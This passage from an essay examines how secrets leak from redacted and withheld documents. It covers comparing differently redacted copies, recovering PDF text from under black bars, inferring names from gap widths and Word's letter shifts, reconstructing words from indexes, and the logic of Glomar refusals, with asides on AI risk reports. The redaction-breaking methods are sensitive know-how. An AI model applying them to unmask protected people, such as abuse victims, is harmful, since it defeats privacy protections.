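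But the translation shows only that someone put the sentence back, which a careful translator might do just to have a complete text. A Soviet document that discusses the deletion, or a reactor plan that changed because of it, would be better evidence. The sentence would have been informative even if nobody had cut it, because it states that the effect nearly stopped the plant, and nobody knows how much more Soviet readers learned from the deletion.

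One reader who owns several copies of the report has since said he found the sentence in the British edition of 1945 and in a 1947 reprint by the US Government Printing Office. McMaster University's catalogue entry for Smyth (1945) lists an edition published in Washington and London, which confirms that the British edition exists but not that it contains the sentence. If he is right, the translators could have taken the sentence from the British edition without seeing one of the 1,000 lithoprints. They would also have had less reason to treat its absence from one edition as deliberate. The US government would still have been printing the sentence two years after removing it, so the Princeton cut could not have kept it secret.

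### How Hansen rebuilt documents

Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of the Thermonuclear Program* reached the public in many copies, each with different passages missing and the word "DELETED" stamped in the gaps. Wellerstein reports that Charles Hansen, the programmer whose letter had ended the Progressive case, combined them into a single version with as few gaps as possible. Hansen did the same with other papers, stapling the different versions of each page, sometimes five or more, into small booklets.

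Several versions exist because agencies keep their own carbon copies, and anyone can request the same document from each agency. Each agency's reviewers consult classification guides, which change over the years and are essentially long lists of statements about anything from a particular number to an entire field of study. A reviewer has to decide whether a sentence implies a listed fact, alone or combined with another sentence, and how much of the surrounding text to remove with it. Two careful reviewers using the same guide can easily cut different lines.

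In an invented example, two reviewers work separately on a three-line memo. Both are told to release nothing that would let a stranger get the key.

| Original memo | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| The museum's spare key is in a small safe. | The museum's spare key is in a small safe. | The museum's spare key is in a small safe. |
| The safe is behind the third bookcase. | The safe is behind the third bookcase. | DELETED |
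| Its combination is 41-7-26. | DELETED | Its combination is 41-7-26. |

Both reviewers followed the instruction. Neither the location nor the combination is useful without the other. But anyone who has both copies can tell from their shared first line that they belong together, and can read the whole memo.

More generally, if D₁, D₂ and so on are the sets of passages removed from each version, the text that remains hidden is

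D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₖ,

meaning the passages missing from every one of the k versions. Each new release can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If Copy A is already public, the second reviewer can still protect the combination by deleting the third line again. Deleting the second line instead protects nothing, and it tells anyone with Copy A that an official thought the location was sensitive. Groves was in the same position in September 1945. The August version had already disclosed that poisoning nearly stopped the Hanford reactors, so no later edition could hide that fact. The same holds for AI developers who publish successive versions of a risk report.

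Wellerstein also has a real example of such a pair. He requested records from the Department of Energy in 2008 and 2010, and each time received a copy of the same 1970 memo about how to set classification rules. In one copy, the department had released the upper excerpt and withheld the lower, and in the other it had done the opposite, so the two copies together give the full text. He suspects that both excerpts were borderline cases and that the perfect fit was a coincidence.

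Comparing versions tends to expose borderline passages and leave the best-protected secrets hidden. Suppose each reviewer independently deletes a passage with probability d. The chance that it is missing from all k versions is dᵏ:

| Chance that one reviewer deletes the passage | Still hidden after 1 release | After 2 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 33% |
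| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |

Real reviewers share guides and sometimes see earlier decisions, so they are not fully independent and these figures probably overstate the leak. Still, a passage that four in five reviewers would delete has only about a one in three chance of staying hidden through five independent reviews. At least one official considered each passage in a composite like Hansen's safe, though perhaps only on its own.

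Hansen compared his copies by hand. For clean typed text, ordinary file-comparison software can do much of this. It finds the longest sequence of words that two copies have in common, uses them to line the copies up, and shows what each copy has in between. Bad scans make this harder because a misread letter shows up as a difference. Comparison works even when both copies were redacted properly, unlike recovering text from the traces left in a single badly redacted file.

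### How often reviewers disagree

The best-known example of inconsistency comes from the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes declassified records. Reviewers released a paragraph in 2001, withheld it in 2003, released it again in 2007 and withheld it again in 2012. Michael Dobbs, writing for the Archive, blamed the whims of individual reviewers. Withholding the paragraph after its release could not make it secret again, and it showed anyone who had kept an earlier copy which text reviewers considered sensitive.

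Wellerstein is more forgiving of such disagreements. He expects them from a system that relies on individual judgment, and thinks reviewers could avoid them only by withholding almost everything in doubt. He prefers fast, arbitrary decisions to slow, cautious ones, because researchers who get an answer quickly can at least appeal it or compare it with other sources.

These cases show that reviewers sometimes contradict each other completely, but not how often. People publish such pairs because they are striking, while documents that two reviewers treated identically go unreported. To measure the rate, an agency would have to have two people independently review each document in a random sample, then compare the results.

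It would also have to measure how many of one reviewer's deletions the other also made, because a reader with both copies can recover any paragraph that only one of them deleted. If two reviewers each delete 50 paragraphs out of 1,000 at random, they will on average treat about 905 of the 1,000 the same way, because both leave most paragraphs alone. But of the 50 that one reviewer deleted, the other will have deleted only two or three.

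Researchers can sometimes learn more about how a censor worked by comparing a redacted text with the complete original. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission published a redacted transcript of the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. Wellerstein (2015), in *Oppenheimer, Unredacted*, compared it with the full version released decades later. Bethe had referred to a new "principle" behind the hydrogen bomb, and the censor changed the word to "idea", apparently because "principle" came too close to describing the secret. The substitution left no gap, so a reader of the published text alone would have no reason to suspect it.

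Elsewhere, a missing line contained nothing classified or even interesting. It was the last line of a page in the original, and it isn't on the commission's own list of deletions. Wellerstein concludes that somebody cut it off by accident in the rush to publish. A foreign analyst who assumed that every gap concealed something would have wasted time on it.

British scientists compiled a secret file of extracts from the redacted transcript that seemed to bear on how the American hydrogen bomb worked. Wellerstein doesn't establish whether the file helped them, but it shows that a capable government thought a published transcript worth searching even after censorship.

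## Redacted PDFs: recovering text from the marks that hide it

Even without another version to compare, a reader may be able to recover text from a redacted file. Sometimes the words are still in the file, underneath the black bar. If the redactor deleted them, the width of the gap can show which words would fit. Another part of the document, such as an index, may also identify a missing word.

### Text left under the bar

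A PDF contains instructions for drawing each page. One instruction prints a line of text, and a later one may draw a black rectangle on top of it. The rectangle hides the text, but the text is still in the file, so anyone can copy it and paste it into another document.

In February 2013, Southwark Council in London published its agreement with the developer Lend Lease to regenerate the Heygate Estate, and readers could copy the text under the redaction bars (Steadman, 2013, *Predicting the text in redacted documents is close to reality*). Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022, *Story Beyond the Eye*) searched an archive of about 10 million US court documents and found the same mistake in 710. The bars covered 6,541 names and, in many documents, entire paragraphs.

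The US Justice Department ran into the problem in December 2025, when a new law required it to publish its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Within days, people on Reddit and TikTok were showing how to copy text from under the bars. Cohen, in *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands’ 2020 civil racketeering case*, confirmed for CNN that this worked in at least one document, from an old lawsuit by the US Virgin Islands against Epstein's estate. The hidden text included an allegation that one of Epstein's lawyers had signed cheques from Epstein's foundation for more than $400,000 to young models and actresses. (His own lawyers have denied the lawsuit's allegations.)

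The department replied that the redactions dated from the original court cases. "We reproduced the documents as we had them in our possession," it wrote (The Washington Times, 2025). Cohen's reporting supports this, tracing the faulty bars to the Virgin Islands attorney general's office, which filed the document in 2021. Lawyers attached it to another case in 2022, and the department then posted that whole case file. The department could still have caught the mistake by trying to copy the text before posting.

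In *A case study in PDF forensics*, Wyatt (2025), writing for the PDF Association, an industry body, examined a small random sample of the 4,085 PDFs that the department released on 19 December and found no recoverable text under the bars. The pages in those files were images, and the department had blacked out the pixels themselves. Wyatt also noticed that the Guardian had illustrated its story about recoverable text with a correctly redacted page.

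A release of more than three million pages on 30 January 2026 went worse. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026), in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files*, reported that readers could reveal some redacted text by double-clicking on it, but didn't establish who had drawn the bars over it. Most of their examples are simpler errors, such as names that reviewers never covered, or covered in one copy but not in another. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, found six copies of one presentation with different parts blacked out in each, so readers could also uncover some text by comparing copies.

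After lawyers told a judge that the release had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims, the department withdrew several thousand documents and blamed "technical or human error". It promised to take down any document a victim flagged, and ideally to repost it with better redactions within 24 to 36 hours, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

Officials' estimates of the error rate differed widely. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche put it at 0.001% of the material, while a spokesperson told Fowler and Diaz that 0.1% of the pages had exposed information identifying victims. The higher figure amounts to more than 3,000 pages. According to CBS News' *Justice Department watchdog launches probe into compliance with Epstein files law*, the department had taken down more than 47,000 files by late February, though bad redactions may not account for all of them. The department's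 inspector general is auditing how it redacted and released the records. Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that the Republican-led committee accused the administration of botching the release.

### The width of the gap

Software that does delete the text usually keeps the rest of the line in place so that the page still looks like the original. This leaves a gap as wide as the missing words. In a typeface such as Courier, where every character has the same width, the gap shows only how many characters are missing. Wyatt points out that readers can count them in some of the Epstein files by looking at the lines above and below. The gap reveals more in typefaces whose letters differ in width, such as Times New Roman, where an "m" is almost three times as wide as an "i".

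Suppose an invented letter in Times New Roman says that a zoo has bought a certain something from a breeder, with a black bar after "bought a". The gap is 6,256 units wide, where 2,048 units equal the size of the type. A reader tries twelve words:

| Word | Width | Fits the gap? | Fits the sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gorilla | 5,347 | No | |
| leopard | 6,142 | No | |
| panther | 6,142 | No | |
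| trample | 6,256 | Yes | No, it is a verb |
| railmen | 6,256 | Yes | No, it is plural |
| martian | 6,256 | Yes | No, zoos don't buy them |
| mineral | 6,256 | Yes | No, it doesn't come from a breeder |
| templar | 6,256 | Yes | No, it is a medieval knight |
| tamarin | 6,256 | Yes | Yes, it is a small monkey |
| dolphin | 6,258 | No | |
| hamster | 6,484 | No | |
| penguin | 6,598 | No | |

In Courier, where every letter has the same width, all twelve candidate words would fit the redacted space because each has seven letters. In Times New Roman, only six fit, and Bland and colleagues use these six as an example of words with equal widths. Grammar then rules out two of the six and context rules out three more, leaving one.

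"Dolphin" is too wide by only two units, or about 0.004 millimetres in 12-point type, which nobody could measure on paper. But a PDF can record positions that precisely, so a reader can tell "dolphin" from "tamarin" using the file but not using a scan of the printed page.

The reader can also be wrong. If the zoo had bought an animal that wasn't on the list but whose name had the same width, "tamarin" would still have looked like the answer.

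### Traces in the neighbouring letters

Some PDFs leak more than the width of the hidden text, because the positions of the visible letters depend on the hidden ones. Microsoft Word internally uses letter widths that differ slightly from those in the PDF's font. When it saves a page as a PDF, it adds up the differences from left to right along each line. Once the total passes about three thousandths of the type size, Word shifts a letter to correct it and resets the total to zero.

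Suppose two names have the same width, but the first leaves the running total at two thousandths and the second leaves it at zero. If the next visible letter adds two thousandths more, Word shifts that letter after the first name but not after the second. Deleting the name from the PDF often leaves the letter where Word put it, so a reader can tell which of the two names was there.

Bland and colleagues spent several months working out Word's rules. They described the rules in their paper and released tools for repairing redactions, but withheld the working models of Word that an attacker would need.

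### How much information leaks

They measured the leak in bits. Each bit halves the list of possibilities, so a leak of b bits cuts a list of N equally likely candidates to roughly N / 2^b. These are their results for a list of 151,671 American surnames in 10-point type, with the number of remaining names worked out from the bits:

| Typeface and origin of the PDF | Bits leaked | Names left, roughly | Chance of guessing right, using how common each name is |
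|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 2.9 | 20,000 | not given |
| Times New Roman, no shifts | 8.2 | 500 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 12.4 | 28 | 59% |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 14.8 | 5 | 81% |

The chances in the last column are high because some surnames are far more common than others, and the attacker picks the most common one that fits. This works well on average but fails for people with unusual names. In a test on two real names from court documents, the method left 24 candidates for one and 210 for the other. The true names were the 14th and 127th most common on their lists, so guessing the most common name would have been wrong both times.

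The risk depends heavily on how many candidates an attacker starts with. Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical Word PDF leaks about 13 bits of information about a surname, and write that an attacker could consistently pick out one person among 8,000. That seems too strong, because although 13 bits can distinguish 8,192 possibilities, if 8,000 people were spread among them at random, only about 38% would share theirs with no one, compared with more than 99% in a group of 50.

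Their simulations with short lists show the same thing. When the missing word was one of 566 country names, its width alone was enough to guess it 77% of the time in Times New Roman and 97% in Calibri. A name blacked out of an AI audit report would be similarly easy to guess if it came from a short public list of pathogens or software products.

### Tests on software and real documents

Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools, which they found by searching the web as an ordinary user might.

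| What was left after redaction | Tools |
|---|---|
| All the text | PDFescape Online, PDFzorro |
| The width of the gap and the shifts in other letters | Foxit PDF Pro, Nitro PDF, PDFelement, Qoppa PDF Studio |
| The width of the gap | iText pdfSweep, OpenText Brava |
| The approximate width, in an image of the page | Adobe Acrobat, Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com |

Adobe disputed that its tool turned pages into images, and one way of using it preserved the exact width and the shifts. PDFzorro also had a locking option that produced an image. Any of these products may have changed since 2022.

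The researchers then searched for redactions that leaked in this way in 3,145 documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, about 19,000 reports by government inspectors general, 678 documents from the Digital National Security Archive and about 25,000 court documents. They counted a redaction only if the PDF still had Word's shifts, the missing text was almost certainly a name, and the redaction was the first on its line. For the archive, they also accepted countries, nationalities and an acronym. They found 778 vulnerable redactions: 711 in the Freedom of Information documents, 58 in the inspectors' reports, 9 in the archive and none in the court documents.

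The researchers report breaking 348 of the 769 redactions in the first two collections, meaning that at least one of the roughly seven million names they tried fit the gap. Only three of the 348 had a single match, and the typical Freedom of Information redaction with any match still had 494 candidates. Some of the candidate lists must also omit the true name. The researchers estimate that about 17% of all cases gave misleading results, which would be more than a third of the 348.

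The nine redactions from the archive were easier because the lists of countries and nationalities are short. Five of them had a single match.

An attacker with 494 candidates would still have to rank them by context. Bland and colleagues thought the language software of 2022 was too imprecise to predict redacted words. The historian Matthew Connelly's Declassification Engine project used machine learning to study declassified text. According to Steadman, Connelly said in 2013 that predicting redacted words might be possible, but that his group hadn't decided whether to attempt it.

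Language models have improved a great deal since 2022. In Lermen and colleagues' tests, models compared candidate profiles. Choosing among the names that fit a redacted gap is much the same task if public sources describe the people concerned. A list of 494 possible names therefore probably offers less protection than it used to.

### An index that identifies the missing word

*Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition* (Schneier, 2020) reported that Slate magazine had worked out many of the redacted names in a deposition by Maxwell, Epstein's accomplice. The deposition had an alphabetical index giving the page and line where each word appeared. Commenters on the post said the redactors had blacked out the sensitive words in the index but left the rest of each entry in place.

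The alphabetical position of a redacted index entry narrows down the hidden word. An entry between "clock" and "coffee", for example, might be "cobbler". The page numbers can then confirm the guess. Suppose the entry lists pages 14 and 88. A black bar covers the word on page 14, but the redactor left it visible on page 88 because it was harmless there, perhaps as part of a street address. A reader who finds "cobbler" on page 88 knows what is under the bar on page 14.

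This would work just as well on paper. Schneier compares it to the 1991 recovery of the Dead Sea Scrolls. One commenter recalled that the scholars who controlled access to some unpublished scrolls had issued concordances, which are indexes of the words in a text, and that someone had reconstructed the text from them.

Other parts of a PDF can also leak information. Bland and colleagues mention a contract between the European Union and the drug company AstraZeneca whose PDF bookmarks disclosed redacted funding information. In the Epstein files, Wyatt found a hidden record of the software the Justice Department used. The record revealed nothing about Epstein, but ordinary PDF software couldn't display it, so the department may not have known it was there.

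### What the defences still reveal

The safest defence is to remove the text before making the PDF. In December 2005, the US National Security Agency advised officials to edit a copy of the original, paste what remained into a blank document, and save that as a PDF, according to Nextgov's *NSA issues redacting guidelines*. If the editor types "REDACTED" in place of a name, Word calculates the positions of the other letters from the new text, so the PDF contains no information about the old name's width.

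The reader can still see where text is missing, and the sentence may show whether it named a person or a place. The word "an" just before the placeholder suggests that the next word began with a vowel. Typing one X for each letter instead would also reveal the word's length.

Courts and agencies can't always change the text before redacting it, because they may have to show that they altered nothing except the redacted words. Bland and colleagues also mention replacing a secret with a believable false word, which could mislead an attacker but would also mislead honest readers.

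A fixed-size placeholder preserves more of the original page. If every bar has the same width and the software also removes the shifts in the other letters, the bar's size reveals nothing about the word. Editors may want a few sizes so that long passages don't look like single words. This reveals little, since a choice of four sizes leaks at most two bits per bar. But if each name gets its own bar, a reader can count the names. A consistent label such as "Person A" is easier to follow, but it lets the reader collect everything the document reveals about that person.

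Removing a whole line or paragraph makes guessing much harder, because many different texts could fill the space. In a sample of 100 redactions, Bland and colleagues judged 26 phrases too long to attack. The gap still shows roughly how much is missing, and the heading above it may give the subject. Readers also lose harmless text they might have needed. A long redaction doesn't help if the wording is easy to find elsewhere, as with the public law in the Nevada template.

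Where the publisher can't remove more text, turning the page into an image makes the width of the redacted gap less precise. In a test on ten lines of text with 235,560 possible names, exact positions separated the names into an average of 2,017 widths, or about 11 bits. An image at 300 dots per inch reduced this to 252 widths, or about 8 bits, although details of how the software draws each letter might reveal more. The page also stops being searchable unless the publisher runs text recognition on the redacted version.

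These changes to the page do not fix an index made from the original text. The publisher has to rebuild the index from the redacted version or leave it out.

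## The Glomar response: refusing to say whether anything exists

A black bar shows that a document exists. Sometimes its existence is the secret, and an agency may try to keep it by saying nothing. But readers can also draw conclusions from silence, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 from the absence of Western papers on nuclear fission.

Flyorov had a personal reason to notice the silence. According to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without anything striking it, in 1940. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the head of the Soviet bomb project, later recalled that "the complete lack of any American response" to this discovery helped convince Soviet scientists that the Americans were building a bomb. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, takes the remark from a book by Herbert York. Scientific Russia's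 *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, an anniversary article, adds that the authorities recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, when intelligence confirmed that the West had a nuclear project.

One ignored paper is weak evidence of secrecy, since scientists ignore most papers and the war had taken many physicists away from their usual research. The disappearance of a whole active field from the journals is much stronger evidence, because it would almost always follow from secrecy and rarely from neglect. Once American physicists had begun publishing on fission, they could have avoided the signal only by continuing to publish, which would have revealed the science.

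The neither-confirm-nor-deny response is an attempt to keep silent without sending that signal. Its American name, the Glomar response, comes from a ship.

### The Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific with nuclear missiles and code equipment aboard. The CIA had the Hughes Glomar Explorer built to raise it from more than 16,500 feet. The industrialist Howard Hughes agreed to front for the ship, which was supposedly a deep-sea mining vessel, according to the historian Bennett (2024) in *The Glomar Explorer Program and Public Release*, an article the CIA reviewed before publication. In August 1974 the ship's claw failed partway through the lift, and part of the submarine fell back to the seabed.

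The Los Angeles Times published a garbled version of the story in February 1975. CIA director William Colby persuaded many editors to hold back the rest, but the columnist Jack Anderson broadcast it on 18 March.

At a White House meeting the next day, Colby recalled the U-2, an American spy plane that the Soviet Union had shot down in 1960. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote that he had wrecked a summit because President Eisenhower publicly acknowledged the flight, not because of the flight itself. Colby advised that "we should not put the Soviet Union under such pressure to respond" (meeting notes, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975). President Ford mentioned a report from Moscow that the Soviets already knew about the story. His officials followed Colby's advice and refused to comment, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

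So Colby wanted silence partly to spare the Soviet Union a public confrontation over something it already knew. This reason does not apply to technical hazards. An official statement may force a government to react, but it matters to someone planning an attack only if it shows that a method works.

Harriet Ann Phillippi, a Washington correspondent for Rolling Stone, then asked the CIA for all its records of trying to talk journalists out of publishing. Under FOIA, an agency could release such records, say that it had none, or say that it had some but the law exempted them. Walter Lloyd, who had managed the project's cover story, devised a fourth reply. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any records, and if it did have any, they would be classified. Lloyd later explained that this would defeat the requester whether or not the records existed.

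### Why a blacked-out page would have answered her

Phillippi wanted to know about the CIA's dealings with journalists over one ship. If the agency had sent her completely blacked-out pages, or a letter saying that the records were secret, she would have learned that it had such dealings and therefore had some connection with the ship. American courts usually also require a Vaughn index, a list of the withheld documents with the reason for withholding each one, which would have shown her how many there were.

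The D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976) compares Phillippi's request to one for a document that says only "yes" or "no" to whether the CIA has such records. An agency cannot redact part of a one-word answer and release the rest.

The CIA could also have given everyone the same answer by always replying that it had no records. But it would have had to lie to some requesters, and after the first exposed lie, people would have stopped believing its honest denials. Congress later accepted this drawback for some FBI files in the 1986 law on counterintelligence records.

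In Phillippi v. CIA (1976), the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court, which had ruled for the agency after reading two secret affidavits. It told the CIA to explain its refusal publicly, in as much detail as possible, before any judge considered secret evidence. The appeals court accepted that the government could sometimes refuse to say whether records existed, but it decided only how the CIA had to justify doing so. Some later accounts wrongly say that it upheld the CIA's refusal. The court had reason to be sceptical, because the government had already disclosed in a Los Angeles tax case that it owned the ship. Papers from that case also described a covert contract and a commercial cover.

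In May 1977 the new Carter administration abandoned the refusal. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. C.I.A.* (1981), the CIA admitted it had 154 documents, released 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withheld four. By the time of the 1981 ruling, the dispute was about the deletions, although Bennett presents the ruling as upholding the neither-confirm-nor-deny response.

In a companion case, the same court considered rumours that the CIA had secretly raised the whole submarine, or that the ship had some other purpose, such as tapping undersea cables. The court concluded that the agency either still had a secret or wished "to hide from our adversaries the fact that it has nothing to hide". Pooling protects an agency's real secrets only if the agency also hides the cases where it has none.

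### How often an agency must refuse

Suppose that an agency receives 1,000 requests on sensitive subjects and has relevant records for 100 of them. Before it replies, the chance that records exist for any one request is 10%. The agency always refuses to confirm or deny when it has records, and does the same for a share q of the requests when it has none. It answers the others truthfully that it has nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that records exist after a refusal is

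0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q).

| Share refused when there are no records (q) | Refusals with records | Refusals without records | Chance that records exist after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 450 | about 18% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 810 | about 11% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

A refusal reveals as much as a blacked-out page when q = 0 and nothing when q = 1, but at q = 1 the 900 people who could have had an honest "no" get no answer. Refusing half of them already lowers the chance to 18%, so an agency that can tolerate a small leak may be able to answer hundreds of people.

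Pooling also can't undo what readers already believe. If newspaper reports have raised their estimate to 90%, it will still be 90% after a refusal at q = 1. By the time Phillippi wrote to the CIA, most people who had followed the story probably thought the agency was behind the ship.

Outsiders can't easily check q either. The National Security Archive's *Neither Confirm nor Deny* (2014) points out that the US government counts these refusals among its full denials (30,727 in the 2013 financial year), so nobody outside the government knows how often agencies refuse in this way. A reader who suspects that an agency refuses only when it has something to hide will take a refusal as confirmation, even if the agency also refuses when it has nothing to hide. A public rule can help, such as President Reagan's 1982 order that agencies refuse to confirm or deny whenever the existence or nonexistence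 of records could itself be classified.

### Giving the same answer every time

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information in the UK, recommends such rules. Its *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information* advises public bodies to decide in advance which kinds of information need this response, use it consistently for requests of that kind, even when they hold nothing, and publish the policy. A tribunal quoted in the guidance explained that if public bodies gave this response only when they held information, giving it would amount to admitting that they held some.

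For example, British prosecutors will not say whether they have information about an extradition until they have arrested the person. If they truthfully denied having information whenever they had none, a fugitive could ask every month and leave the country as soon as the denials stopped. The journalist Stefania Maurizi asked them for correspondence about Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, and two tribunals accepted their refusal. Prosecutors had not confirmed anything about other people in his position either, so the refusal revealed little about him.

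The wording of a request also matters. The ICO thinks a regulator could hardly refuse to say whether it had received any complaints about banks in the past six months, because everyone assumes it has. But it might reasonably refuse to say whether it had received any about one branch in the past month.

Even a careful agency can contradict itself by mistake. In 2014 the NSA sent the reporter Jason Leopold two letters about DISHFIRE, a programme for collecting text messages. It refused in one letter to confirm that the programme existed but, according to the National Security Archive, confirmed it in the other while refusing to speed up his request.

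The stated reason for a refusal can also leak information. British authorities normally have to name the legal exemption they are using. The ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* explains that withholding a record under section 23 shows that the record concerns a security body such as MI5, while citing section 24 alone shows that it does not. Some authorities therefore refuse to confirm or deny that they hold information even when they obviously do, because they can then cite both sections. This avoids the kind of leak caused by the "public safety" label beside a redaction in the earlier example.

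A partial refusal may not hide much. Before Prince Charles married Camilla Parker-Bowles, someone asked the Ministry of Justice about the legal basis for the wedding. The ministry confirmed that it held some legal material but would not say whether this included advice from the Law Officers, the government's most senior lawyers. The Commissioner approved that reply. But the rules at the time required ministers to consult the Law Officers before critical decisions involving legal questions, so anyone who knew the rules could guess that the material probably included such advice.

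### After an official has given the answer

Consistently refusing to answer doesn't help an agency once somebody with authority has disclosed the fact. In 2010 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records on the use of drones by the CIA or the armed forces to kill particular people. The CIA refused to say whether it had any, arguing that an answer would show whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least interested in them.

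In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit rejected this argument and declined to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". President Obama had talked about drone strikes on al-Qaeda suspects during a live online interview, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had given a speech about them. In 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, had told an audience that strikes in Pakistan were very precise. The court found it hard to believe that he had said this when the CIA didn't have a single document on the subject. Nobody had officially admitted that the CIA operated drones, but the ACLU's request didn't depend on that.

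The court relied on what officials had said. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) describes an earlier case, *EPIC v. NSA*, in which the NSA could keep refusing to confirm or deny a partnership despite widespread news reports of it. The FOIA Wiki describes a case in which even President Trump's tweets about the FBI and the Justice Department didn't count as official acknowledgment, because press reports had prompted them. A British tribunal similarly let the police refuse to confirm their interest in a far-right party, even though former officers had discussed it in a BBC documentary.

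This distinction makes sense if the harm comes from an official statement, as Colby feared with the Soviet Union, but the source matters much less if the harm comes from what readers learn. A court may let an agency keep refusing to answer long after readers have decided whether the records exist.

The ACLU's victory was also limited. The judges left open whether the CIA could withhold the records themselves, and the CIA (2013) fell back on a "no number, no list" response, in which an agency admits that it has records but won't describe or count them. The ACLU had confirmed that the records existed, which it could already have guessed, and, more usefully, had forced the CIA to justify keeping them secret.

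### Why silence is harder for a company to keep

An agency can tolerate suspicion, but a company that wants customers may not be able to. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how buyers' suspicion can force companies to disclose even bad news.

Suppose ten companies sell similar products with quality scores from 1 to 10. Each knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Buyers pay according to the quality they expect. If every company kept quiet, buyers would expect the average, 5.5, so the companies scoring 6 to 10 would do better by publishing. Buyers would then expect an average of 3 from the rest, so those scoring 4 and 5 would publish too. The average would fall to 2, prompting the company scoring 3 to publish, and then to 1.5, prompting the company scoring 2 to do the same. Only the company scoring 1 would have no reason to publish, and everyone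 would know its score from its silence.

Economists call this unravelling. It happens only if companies can't lie about their scores, disclosure costs little, and buyers notice which companies have kept quiet. Buyers must also know that each company has a score to publish.

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed what happens without that last condition. Add ten companies that have never tested their products, whose quality also averages 5.5, and suppose they can't prove that they have no results. Buyers now see silence from both groups. If the tested companies scoring 1 to 4 keep quiet along with the ten untested ones, the average quality of the silent products is

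(10 × 5.5 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 14 ≈ 4.6.

The company scoring 5 would gain by publishing, but the one scoring 4 would lose. Unravelling therefore stops there, and outsiders can't tell the companies with the four worst results from those that never checked.

The same pressure works against a neither-confirm-nor-deny policy. A police force that has never bought a controversial device would like to say so, but every force that does makes it easier to identify the ones that have bought it. Pooling works only if those with nothing to hide also refuse, and they have the least to gain from refusing. (METR's option to exit a review silently would have a similar weakness if readers knew that a review was due.)

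### Hiding whether anyone looked

Dye's untested companies also show a drawback of this protection. If an agency gives the same answer whether or not a hazard exists, readers can't tell whether it is protecting a careful assessment or never made one. The ICO even permits a public body to refuse without first checking whether it holds any information. This makes sense for secrecy, since the reply must not depend on what a search would find.

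In an example from the ICO's guidance, someone asked the Cabinet Office for information about climate change that might be held by the National Security Council or a programme for national emergencies. The Cabinet Office refused to say whether any existed, arguing that an answer would help hostile states find gaps in Britain's planning. The Commissioner acknowledged a strong public interest in knowing whether the government had considered climate change as a matter of national security, but still upheld the refusal. If the government had not considered it, the refusal would have hidden that failure from the public as well as from hostile states.

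The campaign group Privacy International (2018) asked several British police forces about IMSI catchers, devices that imitate phone masts to identify nearby phones. The forces would neither confirm nor deny holding records, even of the legislation and codes of practice governing the devices. The Information Commissioner overruled them on those records and on marketing material, but let them keep refusing for several other kinds of record. This seems sensible, because a force can say whether it has rules for a device without revealing whether it owns one, provided that forces without the device have rules too.

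An AI auditor could try to separate the two questions in a similar way, by stating that it tested for a hazard, when, and how thoroughly, while refusing to give the result. In Dye's terms, though, this removes the untested companies from the silent group. If the auditor publishes good results and withholds only bad ones, readers will infer a bad result from its silence. To prevent that, it would have to withhold good results too, depriving the public of reassurance that was safe to publish.

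Someone trusted can still check the result in private, as judges sometimes do with secret affidavits. But nobody who wants the information released is there to challenge what the judge reads. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit therefore wanted the CIA to make as much of its case as possible in public first.

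## The H5N1 papers: withholding methods after the finding was known

Refusing to confirm or deny a finding is useless once it is public. When a US advisory board reviewed two H5N1 papers in late 2011, the press had already reported one team's main result. The board tried to withhold the methods instead, then reversed itself about four months later. By then, nobody had found a workable way to share the methods with only the scientists who needed them.

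### What was public before the review

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but about 60% of the people known to have caught it have died. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

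*H5N1*, an online timeline of the dispute, lists reports on Fouchier's work in Scientific American and New Scientist in September 2011. It says the New Scientist report was about how easily someone could engineer a pandemic. Late that month Fouchier informed the Dutch government and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both teams. The NIH then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review the manuscripts. The idea was already public, so the board could no longer contain what Bostrom calls the idea hazard and could only try to contain the data hazard.

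### What the board asked the authors to remove

On 20 December 2011, the NIH announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but not "the methodological and other details that could enable replication". The journals were free to ignore the recommendation. The NIH statement is reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), and a later World Health Organization (WHO) report in the same volume specifies the research methods and the particular mutations.

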